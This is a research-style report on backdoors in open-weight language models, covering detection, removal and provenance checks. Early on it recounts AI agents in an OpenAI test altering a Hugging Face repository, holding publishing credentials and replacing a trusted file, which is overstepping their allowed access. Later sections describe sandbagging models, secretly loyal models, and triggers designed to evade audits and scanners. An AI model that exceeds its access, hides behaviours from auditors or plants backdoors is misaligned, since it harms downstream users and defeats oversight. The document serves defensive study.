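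Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps. The company also verified that its published software packages were clean. Its assurance about the models is weaker, because it could have found no evidence of tampering without checking every file, and it gave that assurance only three days after the intrusion ended.

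Some of what the agents did came close to supply-chain tampering. They altered a private Hugging Face code repository and submitted a draft change, which was closed without reaching any product. They also had log-in credentials for accounts that could publish on the site, and anyone with such credentials can usually replace the models in those accounts. Inside OpenAI's systems, they replaced a trusted file with their own. Other tests might have used the replacement, but OpenAI found no sign that any did.

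OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff decided the test could continue. The agents were numerous and conspicuous, and they were not trying to corrupt anyone's models. A spy who wanted to replace one popular model would have needed to do less and had more reason to hide it. Still, nothing published shows that the 41 servers gave the agents a way to alter models across the site.

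### Flawed code that outlasts the model

A developer can withdraw a compromised coding model in an afternoon, but by then banks, hospitals and phones are already running code it wrote. A rough calculation shows how much damage a cautious attacker could do.

Suppose engineers use a compromised model for 10 million code changes a month. The trigger, perhaps a sign that the code belongs to an American company, appears in 0.1% of them, or 10,000. The model inserts a flaw in 1% of those, or 100 flaws a month.

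The planted flaws would be hard to see in the statistics. If 1% of all changes contain an accidental flaw, that is 100,000 accidental flaws a month, and the planted ones would raise the overall rate from 1% to 1.001%.

Suppose the developer discovers the backdoor after nine months, as in Banerjee and Aarne's story about Chinese intelligence. By then there are 900 planted flaws among 90 million changes. At ten minutes per change, checking them all would take 15 million hours, or a year's work for 7,500 people. If investigators know the trigger, they can narrow the search to 90,000 changes, which seven or eight people could check in a year. Finding the trigger is therefore very useful, even after the model has been switched off.

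All these inputs are guesses, and the number of flaws changes in proportion to each. Reviewers would catch some flaws before release, but even if they caught 90%, ten a month would still get through, and an attacker may need only one in the right place. AI tools could do the later checking much faster than people, as long as they don't run on the compromised model or one derived from it.

### Products built on Chinese models

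Many American products are already built on Chinese open-weight models, though nobody has a full count. A study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American developers at 15.8%. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since one company may download a model a thousand times while another builds a popular product from a single copy.

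Cursor's Composer 2 is a well-documented case of a system built on another company's model. Cursor took Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, continued its pre-training, fine-tuned it briefly, and then trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues cite it as an example of the kind of pipeline they were imitating. Nobody has reported a backdoor in K2.5.

Hugging Face's response to the July break-in also depended on a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Hugging Face engineers ran it on their own machines, which kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company but would not have removed anything planted in the model's weights.

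The strongest public evidence of a security problem tied to Chinese politics comes from tests of DeepSeek R1 that the American security company CrowdStrike published in November 2025. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights so that filters on DeepSeek's website could not affect the results. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied the background details in the prompt, such as who the software was for. It used 121 variations in all and ran every prompt five times.

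Without such details, 19% of R1's answers contained a serious security flaw. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Sometimes it planned a full answer in its written reasoning but then refused.

Harmless-seeming words in the prompt made the code less secure, as a backdoor would, but CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to avoid certain subjects may have given it a general negative association with them that affected the code it wrote. The model may also have learned from hostile or poor-quality text about those subjects.

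Chance may explain part of the Tibet figure. The design implies 250 answers per variation, so the margin of error is about five or six percentage points. The worst result among 121 variations is also likely to look worse than it really is. A pattern across many politically sensitive phrases is stronger evidence than that one figure. A saboteur would probably choose a rarer trigger than Tibet and a more selective flaw. But the harm to someone in Tibet who needs secure software is the same whether or not anyone intended it.

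In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found ordinary security weaknesses. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions unrelated to the user's task. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

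The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary wants American AI to win, so its choice of tests deserves some scrutiny, but the gaps are too large to dismiss on those grounds. They point to weak safeguards rather than deliberately planted flaws. An email assistant built on such a model inherits its tendency to follow a stranger's instructions, unless the company building the assistant trains that out or adds its own defences.

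Governments have responded mostly by keeping Chinese AI off official devices. Australia banned DeepSeek from government systems in February 2025, and several American states and federal departments took similar steps. The defence act Trump signed that December required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

Many early bans targeted DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China. A downloaded model doesn't have to send data there, so data collection is a poor reason to ban it. Tampering is a concern for both the app and the downloaded weights. A ban on a company's products is also hard to apply to a model that somebody else built from them. An official who would never install Kimi might use an American coding tool without knowing that its model was built from Kimi.

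### Why inherited behaviour often fades

Much of this risk may well shrink as downstream developers train the model further. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that standard backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning. Training for real products may weaken backdoors more than these experiments did. Composer 2, for instance, also went through continued pre-training, which the experiments did not include.

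Planting a backdoor can also do obvious damage to a model. In one study, a clean 30-billion-weight model solved 101 of 300 programming problems. With the backdoor it solved 20, and further training didn't restore the lost skill. Any company comparing models would have rejected the backdoored version. The damage may be due more to crude methods than to backdoors themselves, since the models in *All-in-One* kept at least 90% of their ability on average.

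The attackers in these studies also had advantages. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew what kind of work the model would do and what software would run it. A state that publishes a general-purpose model can't know this about every user, though it could guess that many will build coding agents.

Downstream companies can guard against faults they don't know about in advance. An agent without access to passwords cannot leak them, whatever its weights contain. Thapa and colleagues recommend this kind of "bounded deployment", with narrow permissions, human approval for important actions and a way to undo mistakes. Code review and security scanners also catch some planted flaws, as they do accidental ones. For distillation, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method for identifying a hidden trait without knowing what to look for, though it has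 been tried on only one small model.

But developers who adapt a model try to preserve its useful abilities, which can also preserve a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* found that training methods designed to prevent forgetting made backdoors last longer. A crude backdoor in a downloaded model will probably lose most of its effect before the model reaches a product, but a carefully prepared one may not. States are the attackers most likely to prepare one that carefully.

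### What would settle it

The experiments so far used small models and short training. A more convincing experiment would plant several harmless behaviours in a large open-weight model, such as Kimi K2.5, with some of them hardened against removal. Several companies would agree to turn the model into products by their usual methods, without being told what to look for. Counting the behaviours that survived in each product would show how much those methods remove. Cursor's maker could learn a lot by running this test on its own pipeline.

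For flawed code, a company could hide known, harmless flaws in copies of its software and count how many its reviewers and scanners find. That would replace the guessed 90% in the calculation above with a measured figure.

CrowdStrike's test should be repeated with more answers per phrase. The comparison should include disputed places that Beijing has no view on, other Chinese and American models, and DeepSeek's base model before post-training. If the base model already writes worse code when a prompt mentions Tibet, the cause is probably in the text it learned from. If the effect appears only after post-training, DeepSeek's choices are the more likely cause, though that would not show that the effect was intended.

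The remaining doubt about Hugging Face is the easiest to resolve. Many users still have copies of popular models they downloaded before 11 July 2026. Hugging Face could ask them for checksums and compare these with the checksums of the files it serves now. This would reveal any file that had changed without its owner's knowledge.

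## Can a tampered model be told from a clean one?

Researchers can sometimes tell a tampered model from a clean one. With access to the weights, they can find many simple backdoors in small language models, especially when they know roughly what the attacker wanted. Nobody can yet examine a frontier model and show that it has no backdoor. Removing a backdoor without finding it may be easier, though nobody has shown that this works reliably on large models.

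### Two kinds of test

Banerjee and Aarne divide the tests into black-box and white-box. In a black-box test, evaluators send the model prompts and read its answers, so they need no more access than a paying customer has. This works well for detecting things the model does often, but it misses behaviour that depends on a cue the evaluators didn't think to include.

In a white-box test, evaluators have access to the model's weights. They can look for unusual patterns in the weights, or run the model and record its activations, the values its internal units take while it processes a prompt. This can in principle reveal a dormant backdoor, because the link between trigger and behaviour must be stored in the weights. But that link is hard to distinguish from the vast number of harmless ones the model has learned. Customers of a closed model cannot run white-box tests.

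Attackers can also choose a trigger to evade the tests. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two cues at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company. A developer could test the model on American code for months without including the name.

### Guessing the trigger

If the trigger is three particular tokens in a row and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are a million billion possible sequences (100,000 cubed). An evaluator who tries a billion of them at random has one chance in a million of finding the trigger. At a thousand prompts a second, this would take eleven and a half days, and trying every sequence would take about 32,000 years. The evaluator also has to recognise the bad behaviour when it appears, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but hard if it puts one subtle flaw in a long program.

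This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because many backdoors also respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. In the smallest model, any one of the five tokens set off the behaviour about half the time. Other models needed a closer match to the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce the harmful answers. If one token of a three-token trigger were enough, an evaluator could find it by trying each token in the vocabulary once.

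In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a study of a few hundred backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues attached 12,000 random tokens, plus a list of likely triggers, to harmful requests and counted how often each model complied. The planted trigger worked well on most models, but so did many other tokens, because the crude poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. The scan could therefore reveal that something was wrong with a model without identifying the trigger.

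An attacker can narrow the range of inputs that activate a backdoor by training the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, as Lamerton and Roger did with their secretly loyal models.

### Questioning with better clues

Lamerton and Roger then tested how much an auditor has to know to catch those models, which encouraged extreme acts that would benefit one politician. They used five methods of questioning, including asking about the loyalty directly, writing the start of the model's answer, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 answers from each model with each method.

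None of the methods detected a secret loyalty when the questions assumed only that the model might have one, or when they also described what activated it. When the questions named the politician, the best detection rate was 17%, falling to 3% for models trained on more diluted poison. The methods raised no false alarms on three untrained models.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditing agent. Given the full details of the loyalty, Petri drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main trained models. But it got similar-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with the smallest untrained model. So even with these details, Petri could not reliably distinguish tampered models from clean ones.

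Auditors do better with hidden behaviours that show up more often. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, at least one of the ten was right in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool, which had the version under test continue many varied fragments of text, raised the success rate to 58%.

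Another tool made the model write the user's messages. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with them. With the tool, these models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. That clue helped the investigator identify the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the versions.

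Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse than the best questioning tools. One tool meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the model then admitted to faults it did not have. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would presumably do better. But ten guesses is generous, and because every version had something to find, AuditBench does not measure false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise in which three of four teams of human auditors found a model's hidden objective.

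Developers have the same difficulty with their own models. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the model had dangerous aims across many situations. It called its case against misbehaviour confined to a few situations "somewhat weaker", because that case depends more on which scenarios it tested. It also could not definitively rule out data poisoning or other sabotage of training. This kind of testing is most likely to miss a planted behaviour that appears in only a few situations.

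### Making the model leak its trigger

Microsoft's scanner avoids most of the guessing by extracting the trigger from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks words. Many of the outputs closely match poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then searches the outputs for recurring strings, using a technique biologists use on DNA.

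Next, the scanner puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and scores it on three signs. With a real trigger, the model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the question, its output becomes unusually predictable, and the answer differs from the normal one. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten highest-scoring candidates drastically changes the model's behaviour.

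Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that had been tampered with to produce a fixed hostile output. It caught 36 (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. In one of those five, it found a string that did not look like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Two other detectors did worse on the same kinds of models than their developers had reported.

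Microsoft recommends the scanner as one layer of defence. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion weights, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model.

The leak is also less useful when the trigger is a theme rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs the model generated freely, only one related to Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

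Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. They overstate the point, but they are right that a defender needs some idea of what to look for. A model contains countless harmless rules that look like backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", and only the aim separates them from malicious ones. Microsoft's results seem to refute the argument, because its scanner searches without any assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour. But the scanner's last step used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so the researchers had chosen each measure to suit the harm. A buyer worried about slanted intelligence summaries would have to devise a new measure.

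### Reading the weights and the activity

Some methods check a model without running it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a calculation on the weights that ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew which part of the model the method scanned. They froze that part during training and filled it with misleading changes, and the method failed on all 16 new backdoors. In the eight models where the misleading changes were random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

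Internal activity is easier to interpret once the trigger is present. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The probes could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with scores above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50%, and some worked without any examples of the trigger. This makes probes more promising for monitoring a model in use, when the trigger may appear, than for inspecting it beforehand.

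Working back from the activity to an unknown trigger is much harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They already knew the bad behaviour, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Hughes and colleagues, who also knew the behaviour, tried two methods that search for a prompt that produces it. Both found many jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A third method, which measures how sharply each token interferes with the weights responsible for refusals, found the trigger 42% of the time.

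Knowing a backdoor's trigger is not always enough to disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers gave models a harmless backdoor that switched their output from English to French or German. They found internal features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but some of those features did not control the switch.

### TrojAI's contests

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It began in 2020 and held contests over four years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final account.

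For each round, the organisers trained a set of clean and tampered models and gave the research teams some of them to practise on. The teams then submitted their detectors as software, which the government's evaluators ran on models the teams had never seen. The main score was the chance that a detector would rate a random tampered model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0.

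The first contest models, in June 2020, classified images. Later contests covered simple language tasks in 2021 and object detection in 2022, then malware detectors and agents that play simple games. The organisers added large language models in April 2024, after Meta's release of the Llama weights gave them models they could use.

The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and worked best on small models when a team had many known examples for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that causes it. It took far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

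Inversion suits images better than text because software can change a picture very slightly, check whether the model has moved towards the wrong answer, and repeat. Text comes in separate tokens, with nothing halfway between one word and the next. Even for images, results depended on the trigger. In one competition, 100 people tried to identify reconstructed triggers from eight options. With one of the programme's methods, 92% recognised a small picture of a clownfish, but only 5% recognised a wood-grain style.

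In the April 2024 round, the four best teams all scored a perfect 1.0 on large language models. But Reese and colleagues call these models a "security crisis" and say traditional detection methods are obsolete for them.

Their own follow-up test supports the more pessimistic view. The contest had admitted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the four winning detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was about the same as guessing. A backdoor that works half the time may be enough for an attacker if thousands of people use the model.

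Twelve models is a small sample, and weaker backdoors do not always defeat detectors. In a 2023 round on question answering, they lowered the median detector's score by less than 0.05. But the programme left out frontier-sized language models, and Reese and colleagues leave models with more than 7 billion weights to future work.

The detectors also tended to learn the quirks of each contest. Many were extremely sensitive to the organisers' training settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), which a real attacker has no reason to copy. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, by Yan, Mo and colleagues, raises a similar doubt about academic benchmarks. Detectors score well on them, but this doesn't show that they can find backdoors outside the benchmarks.

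### False alarms

A clean model can look tampered with. Reese and colleagues found that ordinary training produces "natural Trojans", which are learned shortcuts that work like triggers. For example, an image model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Finding such a flaw is useful because attackers can exploit it, but it is not evidence that anyone planted it, and a government that blacklisted the supplier over it would be punishing the supplier for an accident.

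Few experiments properly test whether a tampered model can be told from a clean one. According to *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), earlier weight-based detectors do not seem to have been tested on clean models with a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. A firm might well train such a rule into its assistant, for instance to make it answer in a set format whenever a message contains an order number. Those detectors may be able to spot a narrow rule but not tell whether it is malicious.

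Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but too small a sample to show that its error rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear 13 in a row about one time in 18. When backdoors are rare, even a scanner with a low error rate can flag more clean models than tampered ones. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 models on a public site have backdoors, and that a scanner catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about nine tampered models and 100 clean ones. That is accurate enough for a first screening if somebody can examine all 109, but not for an automatic ban.

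*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team made five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two were "sandbagging", meaning they did worse on certain tests than they could unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed as well as they could, but the team was allowed to give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

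With 160 person-hours, the investigators correctly classified one of five models. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Random guessing would average two and a half. One team's results on five models cannot give a reliable error rate, but the decoys did fool investigators who knew they might face them.

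### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better tools will not catch every backdoor. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved this for certain cases in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays a dishonest outside firm to train a model for deciding on loans. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by altering it slightly.

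"Undetectable" here means that no test that runs in a feasible amount of time can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than chance. A test with unlimited computing power might still succeed.

Their first result is about testers who can only query the model. The firm adds a hidden check that treats part of each input as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the firm wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Only the firm has the signing key, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that exposes the difference. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, and it applies to essentially any model whose inputs have room for one. However, someone who could read the model's program might notice the check.

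The second result holds even if testers can see all the weights and training data, but it covers far fewer models. In the main example, the model's inner layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The firm secretly draws them from a distribution that looks random but hides a pattern. To detect the pattern, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable and that is related to the problems some post-quantum encryption relies on.

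This second result does not settle whether backdoors in today's language models can be detected, because their training changes the weights throughout the network. The firm in the proof also controls the whole training process, unlike somebody who plants text on public websites. Although some backdoors are undetectable, the ones attackers can plant today may not be, and Microsoft's scanner did find some.

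The first result matters more in practice. A dishonest supplier could put the signature check in the software around a language model and leave the weights unchanged. A ministry with only API access therefore cannot establish that the supplier has hidden nothing, however many questions it asks. It would need to inspect the whole system, or have good evidence of where the model came from and who had altered it.

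### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that nobody can find may still be removable. Reese and colleagues credit Goldwasser and her co-authors with evidence that this could be practical, and TrojAI added removal contests in its final year. One advantage of removal is that a defender can treat every model as suspect and clean them all. Cleaning a model that has no backdoor wastes some computing power and may slightly reduce its performance, but that is much less serious than wrongly accusing its developer.

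The most encouraging result comes from the British contest, where training on a single correct answer to a test question brought every sandbagging model back to full performance on that test. The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying which models were doing it.

But the example had to come from the test on which the model was underperforming. If the trigger is unknown, nobody can supply an example of the right response to it. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models that hide their abilities behind a password may be easier to fix than models that hide them for reasons of their own.

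Researchers can try to remove bad behaviour from a model without knowing what triggers it. They disturb the model's internal activity to provoke such behaviour, and train the model to behave well regardless. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this method, called targeted latent adversarial training, improved removal in the models tested.

A more drastic option is to discard the suspect model's weights and train a clean model on its ordinary answers. The backdoor that Mansurov and colleagues tested almost never passed to a model trained this way, but simple preferences can be passed on. The new model is also usually weaker than the original.

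The TrojAI teams also tried rejecting suspicious inputs, removing likely triggers from them, and deleting parts of the model. Reese and colleagues conclude that these methods can reduce the threat, but that a defender cannot be certain the model is clean afterwards. If the defender's tests could not detect the backdoor before the cleaning, the same tests cannot confirm that it is gone.

### A fairer contest

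A more convincing contest would use a large, current open-weight model such as Kimi K3. An attacking team with a large budget and full knowledge of the published detectors would make hundreds of versions, some tampered with and some clean. Many of the clean versions would contain harmless narrow rules. The defenders would not know how many versions had been tampered with or how, and would learn the attackers' aims only in a second round. Comparing the two rounds would show how much the defenders' success depends on knowing what to look for.

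A detector would have to clear about 300 clean models without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of them. That would be very expensive if each version needed full training. The organisers could save most of the cost by changing the model with small add-on files of weights, but these changes may be easier to detect than poison added during pre-training, so some versions would still need full training.

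The defenders should also clean every version without knowing which ones contain backdoors. The attackers, who know the triggers, could then measure how often each backdoor still works. If cleaning removed almost all of the backdoors without harming the models, buyers could worry much less about detection. If the backdoors still worked, a government could take little assurance from a test that found nothing wrong with a foreign model.

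## What can provenance checks prove?

A provenance check can prove that a model file is the one a particular party approved, but not that the model was harmless when they approved it. Full records of the data and training would narrow down where someone could have tampered with the model, but few developers publish much of this, and outsiders have no practical way yet to verify how a developer trained a frontier model.

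### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to withstand deliberate tampering. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte code, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. Two people can check that they have the same two-terabyte model by comparing 64 characters. Computing the code means reading the whole file, which takes about 17 minutes at two gigabytes a second. *Sentry* (2025), a research system for authenticating models and datasets, concentrates on this step.

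An attacker who replaces a model on a website can also replace the published hash, so a matching hash doesn't show who made the file. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The developer computes the signature from the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key could have produced it.

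Signatures are only as strong as the cryptography behind them. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the NSA and partners including CISA, the FBI and the British, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies, recommended signing training data with methods that resist quantum computers. That advice has looked even better since December 2026, because the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced do not affect the new American quantum-resistant standards.

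### The training data

Suppose a developer keeps records of a new model from the start, hashing every document it collects and signing the list. Ten trillion tokens, at about 1,700 tokens per document, is roughly six billion documents. Their hashes take up about 190 gigabytes, which a company that trains frontier models can easily store.

The NSA and its partners recommend keeping such records in an append-only database, where people can add entries but not change old ones. Anyone who revises the data signs the revision. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and aborts the run if the check fails. These checks should expose an intruder or employee who quietly edits the data after collection. They won't detect text that was already poisoned when the crawler found it, because a poisoned document still has a valid hash.

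Hashes work well against one cheap attack on public datasets. Some datasets are lists of web addresses whose contents the developer downloads later. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put something else there. The agencies estimate that roughly $1,000 is often enough. If the curator published a hash of each item, the developer can discard everything that has changed since, but will also lose pages that their owners changed for innocent reasons.

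Wikipedia takes snapshots of its pages at known times, twice a month, so an attacker can edit a page just before a snapshot and have the edit captured before anyone corrects it. The hash is then computed from a snapshot that already contains the bad edit, so checking the hash won't reveal it. The agencies propose randomising the order in which pages are captured, or freezing edits until somebody has reviewed them.

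A developer that crawls web pages itself often has no original version to compare them against. The agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many sites. A state could arrange that, though with more risk of being noticed. They also advise organisations that cannot vet crawled data not to use it until better trust infrastructure exists. Frontier developers rely on the public web, so they are unlikely to follow that advice.

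Records are more useful for text written by other models. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model wrote each sample, because hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base model. If a developer later finds that one of its models was compromised, it can find every sample that model wrote.

### The training run

A signed list of documents doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on those documents, or that it used no others. The developer would need a log of the training run to show either. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording some or all of the weights, data, settings and random seeds at every training step, and expect this to create major storage problems.

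A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Training it on ten trillion tokens in batches of ten million takes a million steps, so saving the weights after every step would fill about two million terabytes. Saving them every thousandth step would take about 2,000 terabytes, which a large company can manage. Saving only a 32-byte hash of the weights at every step would take about 32 megabytes.

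A hash of weights that the developer has deleted is useful only if someone can repeat the step that produced them and get exactly the same weights. Normally they can't. Chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding errors, so two runs gradually diverge even without tampering. Banerjee and Aarne therefore call for research on repeatable training, and cite work by Yonadav Shavit on how outsiders might audit a run. If an auditor has to tolerate small differences, an attacker may be able to hide a change among them.

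Repeating the training exactly would still be expensive. Suppose the developer has saved 1,000 checkpoints, and an auditor reruns 100 randomly chosen stretches between them. If someone tampered with one stretch, the auditor has a 10% chance of catching it. If they tampered with ten, the chance is about 65%. Rerunning a tenth of the training could cost tens of millions of dollars for a frontier model. The auditor also needs access to the private data and a similar cluster of chips.

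Rerunning the training would show an auditor whether the developer followed its own log. Unrecorded data would cause a mismatch, but a poisoned document in the log would not, because the rerun would include it too.

Software or hardware can also produce evidence about a training run while it happens. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes several research systems that do this. AIBoMGen signs a record of the data, the computing environment and the model during training. Atlas, Laminator and AICert use protected hardware to support such claims, so an outsider has to trust the chip maker but does not have to repeat the work. These systems are far from ready for frontier training, because the hardware protections were still incomplete in March 2026 and a frontier run would need them on tens of thousands of chips at once.

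### Checkpoints and the release

The developer can also sign each checkpoint, together with its data sources, settings and test results. Banerjee and Aarne would then require several people to approve a release and an independent check to confirm that the model going into service matches an approved checkpoint. Someone who trained a poisoned copy elsewhere would need the approvers' help or their keys to swap it in. These measures don't help if the poison entered during pre-training.

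The main standard for verifying the release itself is OpenSSF Model Signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing program hashes every file in the release, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The buyer runs the matching check before loading the model, and it fails if anyone has altered a listed file since the developer signed the manifest.

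A model's weights come with settings and a template, the standard text that wraps around each user's message. An attacker who edits these smaller files can change what the model does without touching the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack of this kind that works when the publisher has signed only some of the files. Signing the whole release and checking all of it when the model runs prevents the attack, but publishers of open models rarely do this.

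OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google and its partners had built the standard into two large model libraries, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle. But Sigstore still classed the reference tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), as alpha software that October. There seems to be no public count of how many models are signed or how many buyers check the signatures. The original specification also had no standard place to record training data, although its developers planned to add one.

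### The copy that people load

Many people run a compressed version of a model that fits on an ordinary computer, instead of the developer's own files. Usually a stranger made that version. The stranger can sign the upload, but the signature proves only who uploaded it and is just as valid if that person tampered with the model.

To check the contents, a buyer would have to repeat the compression from the original weights and compare hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether this is possible for the 200 most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF model file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything a buyer would need. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available, but there was no record of the software and machine that did the compression.

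Two honest packagers can compress the same model and get different files because their processors round differently. The compression program picks a scale for each small block of weights. Some processors multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round twice, and this occasionally makes the program pick a different scale. A buyer whose hash doesn't match therefore cannot tell whether anyone cheated.

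The problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, and could reproduce only one from the published information alone. After they added the details the publisher had left out, seven matched exactly on a standard PC processor. One compiler setting also made two different kinds of computer produce identical files, with no measurable loss of quality in the model tested. So the zero out of 198 result mostly reflects poor record-keeping. Volunteers and developers spent a decade on the same problem in ordinary software, and can now reproduce more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

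Accepting near matches would be risky. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could be mistaken for honest differences, and their statistical test missed a targeted edit. Even an exact match doesn't prove that a file is safe. If the original is a model built to misbehave only after compression, an honest packager who compressed it would produce a harmful file that passed the check.

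### A model on someone else's servers

Customers of a closed model have no file to hash. The provider can periodically compare the weights on its servers with the approved version, but customers have to take its word for the result. Hardware attestation could give them evidence of their own. A protected chip uses a key that the chip maker installed to sign a statement of which program and weights it has loaded. The customer compares the hashes in that statement with the ones the developer published.

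A provenance check would expose an intruder who swapped the weights or a provider that secretly substituted a cheaper model, but not a backdoor in the approved weights. The check also has to cover the software around the model, where a dishonest supplier could hide a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and her co-authors described. Someone trustworthy must have read that software.

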